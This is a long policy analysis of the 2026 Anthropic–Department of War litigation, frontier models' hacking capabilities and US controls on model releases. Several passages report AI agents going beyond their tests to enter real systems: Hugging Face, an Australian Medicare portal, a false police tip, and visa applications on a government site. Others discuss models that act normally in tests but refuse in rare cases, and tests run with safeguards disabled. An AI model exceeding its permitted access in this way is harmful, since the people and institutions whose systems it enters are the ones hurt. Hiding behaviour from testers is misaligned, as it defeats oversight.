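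The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with Claude could simply not buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The majority later held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

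The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The courts may have differed partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the February 27 social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics at length.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *The D.C. Circuit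 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had appeared by early December.

### Why retraining counted as a security risk

Anthropic's main technical defense was that it has no "kill switch." Once the department installs a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it or turn it off. By August the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

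The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic could not reach a model once it was installed, but also considered future versions. Anthropic decides during training how each new Claude will behave, and the judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." They counted this training as manipulation under the 2018 law if it could lead Claude to refuse a military task. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

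If the best models are only months ahead of their rivals, a military that keeps an old copy soon loses most of its advantage, so it has reason to install new versions. But the department chooses when to install each version and tests it first, and Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden problem. They might miss one, since a model could behave normally in tests and refuse only in a rare situation that nobody had thought to simulate. According to Lawfare, the government said it feared undisclosed guardrails of this kind, built to carry out the company's private view of morality.

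The government's reasoning could apply to every frontier lab, because they all decide during training what their models will refuse to do. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other labs by refusing the department's terms. But signing them would still have left Anthropic able to retrain Claude, and the government argued that the company might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said.

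The two arguments are consistent if the refusal is evidence of how Anthropic would use an ability that all labs have. The refusal is reasonable evidence that the company might openly refuse again, but much weaker evidence of secret sabotage, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the choice to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." If the ruling stands, a lab that wants military work has reason to avoid training its models to refuse lawful military tasks, and perhaps to avoid publishing principles that suggest it might do so. But the ruling only lets the department exclude a lab, not rewrite the model's values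 or order the lab to train a different one.

### Other labs and the reported use of Mythos

The department had largely replaced Claude by September. Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This included all the work on Maven, a military system run by the software company Palantir. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying that users preferred the replacements, but his account still indicates that Maven used models from OpenAI and xAI.

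Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the best supplier can change from month to month. The department also offers ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes with Claude at home. He blamed the platform, which did not let him build agents or connect a model to his inbox, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is better.

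Meanwhile, other parts of the government were interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic said in court that it had given government partners access to the model, and that Amodei had held productive talks at the White House on April 17. The NSA and NASA began using Mythos around the same time, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin. Reports in early June suggested that the NSA was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

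Of these claims, Anthropic's statement that it gave agencies access is the best supported. The claims about the NSA's use of Mythos and the Chinese targets rest on press reports about secret work. The Cairo Review only presumes that the purpose was to prepare attacks. If the reports are right, the NSA's use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with the designation, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

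### Replacing a supplier or taking control

The dispute is evidence against the idea that military reliance leads directly to a government takeover. Claude was already part of classified systems, yet the department replaced most of it in about six months because other labs would accept its terms. When labs compete, replacing a supplier is easier than compelling it. Excluding Anthropic also leaves the government with less say over the company's models than it had as a customer.

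Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic's cooperation and to exclude it as a supplier. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the second implies that it is a danger. They are consistent as bargaining tactics, because both make it harder for Anthropic to refuse. Hegseth probably chose exclusion because he had other suppliers.

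As a buyer, the department had little direct leverage over Anthropic. The $200 million agreement was worth about one day of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban was a bigger threat. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Some of that pressure remained even where the ban had no legal force. The government said in court that the designation under the 2011 law would let contractors use Claude in work for other customers, and even to write software for military systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling on the 2018 law, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors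 to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic kept its red lines and still grew quickly, so the government's buying power did not change the company's terms. That buying power may have had more influence on the terms of the labs that took over the work. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and any lab can now see the possible consequences of raising them.

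Replacing a lab works only while another supplier is nearly as good. The government could also adapt an American open-weight model, but by Raschka's measure the best one was about six months behind in December 2026. The continued interest in Mythos suggests that agencies will work with a lab they have officially shunned when it offers something they cannot get elsewhere. If one lab moved a year or more ahead in a capability the military needed, it could more easily insist on its own limits, and officials would have a stronger reason to carry out Hegseth's threat of February 24.

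## Safety risk as a reason for government action

The hacking ability that reportedly made Anthropic's Mythos useful to the NSA also alarmed officials who protect networks. They feared that criminals or hostile states would misuse such a model, and that a model might do damage without being told to. Three arguments support government action on these risks: most of the harm would fall on people outside the lab, governments and labs each have information the other lacks, and a lab racing its competitors may not slow down unless they do too. Depending on the argument, the natural response is liability, testing, licensing or, in a few cases, direct control, but none of the arguments requires the government to own a lab.

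### From Mythos Preview to Zero Energy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available (Fortune, 2026). Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave access for defensive security work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start on fixing them.

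The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, soon confirmed much of this. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which had been solved by any model before April 2025. The model also completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished the attack, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

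Mythos changed the debate in Washington. The Cairo Review links it to the administration's internal arguments that led to the June 2026 executive order on model releases.

On December 1 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route that its designers had planted for models to find.

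| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test conditions limit what follows from this. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the results don't describe the versions OpenAI sells, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network on their own once they have a foothold. They are weaker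 evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, and no evidence about whether they can avoid human defenders.

Switching off the safeguards makes the test less relevant to ordinary customers but more relevant to a government worried about stolen weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. At $168 an attempt, cost would not be much of an obstacle.

Other tests also showed a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

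Real attacks have increased more slowly than these scores. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply.

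### Agents that reached real systems

Some incidents involved no attacker. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while taking security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reran the hardest tasks from that test in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

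Agents also got into government systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Fortune reported that a small Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the police learned of it two months later.

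These incidents apparently did little damage, but an agent that can enter a health ministry's portal by accident could do more harm there if it were more capable or had a worse goal. In both the Australian and Philadelphia cases, the public body had to wait months for the company to tell it what had happened.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion. A firm worth $200 billion can lose no more than its full value, so its own expected loss is only $0.2 billion, even if courts took everything it has. It therefore has too little reason to pay for safeguards, just as a lab has too little reason to protect its model weights. Economists use the term "externality" for the part of the loss that the firm ignores.

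The usual remedy is liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes. The firm in the example might ignore the risk without liability, but would spend up to $200 million on prevention if it were liable, which is still $800 million too little.

Liability works worst for small companies, because they can't lose more than they are worth. If a release had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion, but a startup worth $2 billion would have an expected loss of only $2 million. Anthropic's November valuation of $1.5 trillion would in principle cover the whole $1 trillion, but a disaster on that scale would destroy much of the company's value before any court could collect. Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for the full risk if an insurer charged $1 billion for the release. However, the insurer would need $1 trillion to pay a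 claim, and would have to estimate a 0.1% chance of something that had never happened.

When a model could cause more damage than any company could pay for, it makes more sense to check it before release. A government could require tests and, if the possible damage were large enough, refuse a license until the developer fixed the problem. Car makers and drug companies work under rules like these without being owned by the state.

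Under public ownership, taxpayers would bear the losses from a harmful release, but the officials who approved it would not pay personally. Victims might even be worse off, because people can generally sue a government only as far as it allows. Public ownership would also leave damage abroad unaccounted for, because a government has less reason to consider it than damage to its own voters.

### What governments and labs each know

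Intelligence agencies may know which networks a hostile state has already entered, or which step is delaying a weapons program. They can't share all of this with a lab, so the lab may not know which of its model's abilities would help an enemy most. The lab has the model, records of what the model did, and experience getting good work out of it. Officials would see little of this from outside.

The response is joint testing, with a duty to report incidents. Zero Energy is a good example of joint testing because the NCSC knows how real attackers behave and OpenAI could supply a model without its safeguards. But its timing shows that testing may have little influence by itself. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the system card, its safety report on the model, on November 17. Four days would leave little time to fix a serious problem, and OpenAI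 still decided when to release the model. A government that wants test results to affect releases needs either the company's agreement or a licensing power.

In some areas, neither developers nor governments know enough to judge the risk. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A government could pay for more trials, but it would have the same trouble keeping up with new models.

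A government could share secrets with a lab without buying it. A private lab can get a security clearance, as Anthropic did, and its employees could then help design classified tests.

### Why a lab may not slow down alone

Suppose five labs each add a 0.1% chance of disaster per year. If one pauses for a year, the total risk that year falls from about 0.5% to 0.4%, and that lab loses a year's progress. If its customers move to a less careful competitor, the total risk may not fall at all. Even a lab whose leaders care only about safety could therefore decide to continue.

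Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without regulation, according to Semafor. In a 2025 update to its own framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though only if the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

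Labs have an interest in this argument because it excuses them from a costly promise. OpenAI's behavior in August 2026 is also some evidence against it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, held back a large training run until August 28, and delayed parts of Astra's release. So a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks, at least after an embarrassing incident, but nobody has yet tested whether one would do so for a year.

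Restraint by one company also has limited effects. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it in the AI Security Institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The race argument supports a rule that applies to every frontier developer, such as a license that requires adequate safeguards. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Labs could also agree to slow down, but competition law may prevent this. If the government bought one lab, the others would keep racing. Buying all the American labs would end the race between them, but the government would then be racing China directly and might hurry more than the companies did.

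The case for direct control is stronger where a license would be too slow or too weak. Officials might need to stop a training run that was already going wrong, or take custody of weights that a private company couldn't protect from a hostile state. Even then, they would need authority only over that run or those weights, and could leave the company's shares and other products alone.

### When a lab calls its own model dangerous

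The leading labs have written down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's scale has two main levels. The company must reduce the risk from a "High" model before releasing it, and a "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

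On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. Among other things, Astra had taken over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI still planned to release the model, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

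Anthropic also has thresholds for other dangers. It would consider one met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had helped double the pace of AI progress. At that point, it recommends that every developer restrict what anyone, including its chief executive, can do with the models.

The Cairo Review argues that once a lab withholds a general-purpose model because of what it can do, the lab has conceded the main premise of state control. This makes the government's task easier, because officials no longer have to prove over the company's objections that the model is dangerous, and need only argue about who should control it. They could also copy the company's threshold into law. By choosing which companies could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic also decided which of them would find their security flaws first. JPMorganChase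 was a launch partner, and a smaller bank might reasonably ask why a private company should make that choice.

But Anthropic conceded less than the Cairo Review suggests. It accepted that somebody had to limit access, which doesn't mean the government had to. The limits may also be temporary. By June Anthropic was offering the public Fable 5, a version of the more advanced Mythos 5, although the government soon suspended access to it for a time. If safeguards can make a dangerous model fit for general use, there is a stronger case for checking the safeguards than for taking over the lab.

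If a Critical rating brings in the government, relying on the labs' own ratings also gives a lab a reason to rate a Critical model High. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, so a lab could often defend the lower rating honestly. Independent tests make that defense harder. The Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, and similar tests could one day show that a lab had rated its model too low.

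### Expertise, military interests and power

Governments may not understand the technology well enough to control it. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models beat it the first time the institute used it. The institute has also had to raise its forecasts repeatedly this year. Still, it produced a useful measurement, reported its own setup error, and hired outside experts where it needed them. A lack of expertise counts much more against government ownership of a lab than against government testing, because building the next model takes more knowledge than finding problems in an existing one.

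The government may also care more about military advantage than safety. The Cairo Review notes that the NSA must both protect American networks and attack foreign ones. If it uses a model to find a flaw in common software, it can report the flaw and make everyone safer, or keep it secret to use in an attack. Britain has a similar conflict, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

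The usual answer is to keep the testers separate from the military and intelligence agencies. The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science department and publishes many of its results. For a government-run project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. These rules would help, but they might not survive the pressure of a race. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such a project to exist mainly to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and a board that kept stopping it would work against that purpose.

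A lab under state control could also give a few officials too much power. Defenders of state control can reply that a few executives already hold this power and voters can't remove them. Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards include protected channels for dissent and a plan for dealing with an attempted power grab inside the project. But outside checks are probably more reliable. Anthropic could take the Defense Department to court, and win one of its two cases, because it was a separate company rather than a lab inside the department. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Licensing by a public regulator, with a right of appeal, would keep power more divided than state ownership would.

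### The limits set by open-weight models

Controlling a few labs does little about models that anyone can download. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models. An American regulator could make labs check their customers and cut off the resellers, but it could not recall an open-weight model, especially one from a Chinese company.

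Open-weight models take three months or more to catch up with a new model. If a government or a lab restricts the new model for that long, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. This is the best argument for limiting release even though open-weight models catch up, and it is the idea behind Project Glasswing. The approach works only if users also install the fixes. The argument supports short limits on release while software is urgently repaired, but it gives little support to permanent control, because attackers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro even if the government owned every American lab.

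## Government control over model releases in the United States in 2026

Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026, when no federal agency had obvious authority to require it. Two months later, although Congress had passed no new law, a federal order led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for every customer in the world.

### Testing by agreement

After CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced new agreements on May 5, five labs were letting the government test models before release. CAISI could warn a lab about what it found but could not make the lab delay a release.

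Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order that would go further. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony.

The final executive order sets 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind, a 90-day delay could have used up nearly all of a lab's lead over them.

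Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as a way to put off a decision on binding rules, since it does not require companies to share anything about their latest models.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and choose a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

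A developer could check for itself whether it had passed the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A hacking test measures the danger more directly, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for a lab to train a model to score just below the threshold. However, secrecy also means that a developer can't know whether its model is covered without asking the government. The test covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

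Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." Many news reports, such as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), instead count the 30 days back from public release. The difference matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organizations. If the period depended on public release, the government might never have received early access to Mythos Preview. Under the order's wording, it could have had the model from early March, a month before Apple or JPMorganChase.

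Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab could comply by offering access for only a weekend. The order also has no provision for bad test results. Officials can see the model, but the section gives them no power to delay its release.

The framework is meant to let labs and the government choose together which trusted partners receive the model next. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic alone had decided whose security flaws Mythos Preview would find first. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A company choosing its own launch partners would be unlikely to start with these organizations. But the order has no rule for settling a disagreement over a particular partner.

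The NSA's double role complicates early access. If the agency receives a model a month before the defenders do, it could spend that month looking for flaws to exploit. The order partly addresses this risk by limiting how the agency can use and disclose what it receives. The framework that the agencies wrote later determines how strict those limits are.

Under its last clause, Section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only Section 3, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. So if an agency used an older law to stop a model, the developer could not sue on the ground that Trump had promised not to require licenses.

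### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On June 12, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because a government agency had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

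Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it shut the models down for everyone, probably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality, especially for people who reached the models through another company's software. Read literally, the order would also have stopped Anthropic's own foreign employees from working with the models. Some access returned on June 26, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the announcement.

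The government did not publish or explain the directive at the time, so its reasons are known mainly through Anthropic. According to the company, the directive cited "national security authorities", and officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

That reply is weaker than it sounds because the same flaw does more harm in a more capable model. If Fable 5 was better at hacking than its rivals, officials could reasonably have treated it differently. But they would have needed to show that the bypass gave users those stronger abilities, and outsiders could not judge whether it did without a published explanation.

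Just Security considers another explanation, that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. The timing makes this suspicion understandable. But the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it wanted to punish the company. Officials also intervened over an OpenAI model, although with a request rather than an export directive.

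### Which law the government used

The directive reportedly came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so its most likely legal basis, according to Just Security, is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department uses this law to control goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can privately notify a company by letter that a particular activity now requires a license because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. This notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, takes effect without a public rule or comment period.

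Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters named particular customers. The June directive apparently covered every foreign national and applied to models that had not previously been under export controls. Just Security calls this breadth unprecedented. The directive was also a sharp change of policy. In May 2025, the department had announced the end of Biden's AI export rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

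If the government relied on this law, its case had two weak points. The first was that the power Just Security describes concerns weapons of mass destruction, and a way around a model's safeguards is not obviously connected with them. It might be if those safeguards block help with biological or chemical weapons, but officials did not publicly say that they did.

The other question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no software or technology. Anthropic could have argued that the same reasoning applies to a hosted model. The government could have answered that the model's output may be controlled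 technology, such as a working design for a weapon. It could also have answered that the 2018 law covers some support that Americans give to foreign weapons programs even when nothing crosses a border.

Anthropic had good reason to negotiate, whether or not the directive was lawful. A court might well have ruled for the company, but the case would have been hard to win. The 2018 law exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that the department had acted entirely outside its legal authority. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. A lawsuit would have taken months, and the models would have stayed off during that time.

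The department can attach conditions to an export license, which gives it more influence than if it could only approve or refuse one. It can therefore suspend a model and then bargain over the terms on which the model returns.

### The GPT-5.6 request and the August framework

The administration dealt with OpenAI less formally, asking the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request had no legal force, but since June 12 every lab has known that the Commerce Department can follow a request with an order that can take effect the same day. Companies can take this into account even if no official mentions it.

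Informal requests are quick, and they let officials respond to a particular model without writing a rule that may be out of date within months. But they leave little record for anyone to check. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI agreed to a limit willingly, because it found the evidence persuasive, or because it feared being treated as Anthropic was. If it agreed out of fear, the government was using a power that Congress never clearly gave it.

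The June order's 60-day deadline passed on August 1, and the agencies completed the voluntary framework that month but did not publish it. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking benchmark secret, but it is less clear why the public should not know how long a review takes, who can see the results, or what a lab agrees to do if its model fails.

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that by early October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a process managed by the Commerce Department. So three of the leading American labs were taking part within about two months. Cheng and Katzke's account of gradual escalation fits this period fairly well, although the government used its strongest instrument, the export directive, before the mild one was ready.

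### The September accord

The White House then moved away from tighter control, even though several labs' models had broken into outside systems over the summer. On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document in which the companies promise to police themselves.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISI in May, while Microsoft had an agreement but did not sign the accord.

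The accord has four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't enter other systems by accident.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
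3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks use a similar structure to manage financial risk. An independent committee could do some good, since it is harder to ignore than a worried engineer. On the day of the signing, a New York Times report described OpenAI executives dismissing internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that safety staff could report to directly might have heard those warnings.

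But every report in this structure ultimately goes to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the government test results or a right to delay a model. The accord mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

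Securities law gives officials a better argument for the accord than moral obligation does. According to Curi, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and others in the administration think that outside audits and reports to the board can expose companies to lawsuits under that law. If an auditor told the board that a model's safeguards didn't work and the company then assured investors that they did, shareholders could sue for fraud, with the written audit as their main evidence.

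This threat is real for Google, Meta, Nvidia and, since its IPO in November, Anthropic. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so it has fewer duties to disclose, though it still may not lie to the people who buy them. The larger problem is that securities law protects investors, while people who own no shares would bear most of the harm. The law pushes a company to be honest about a risk, but the company can go on taking that risk once it has disclosed it. Anthropic, for example, had already warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

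Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The order kept the existing legal definition for now and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, according to ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). The new name does not change who may release a model, but a new statutory definition could matter later if Congress used it to decide which companies a law covers.

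### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

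The Force has until about the start of February 2027, 120 days in all, to do its work. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome is to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He argued against detailed legislation because fixed rules could soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. The administration is divided. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the model reviews, while Sacks and Michael worry that oversight would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Because Michael is on the Force, it is less likely to propose formal licensing.

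Within a week, however, on October 9, the Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement published by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed that month included 20 visa applications that a test model had submitted through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them.

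The statement cited no law that creates this duty and no penalty for ignoring it. It referred instead to the "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured from the labs, apparently the accord of ten days earlier. Under the accord's four layers, bad news goes to the company's board, not to the government, so the Force had added a new duty to a voluntary document and described it as an obligation.

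This is very weak as law, but a lab would probably comply anyway. One reason is fear of an export directive. Another is that the June order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to enter computers illegally. A company whose agent accidentally got into a government system would want to show that nobody intended it, and reporting the incident promptly is an easy way to do that.

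### The testers' independence

These arrangements depend on people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million on compute and infrastructure roughly every two hours.

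The center has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been standing in. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

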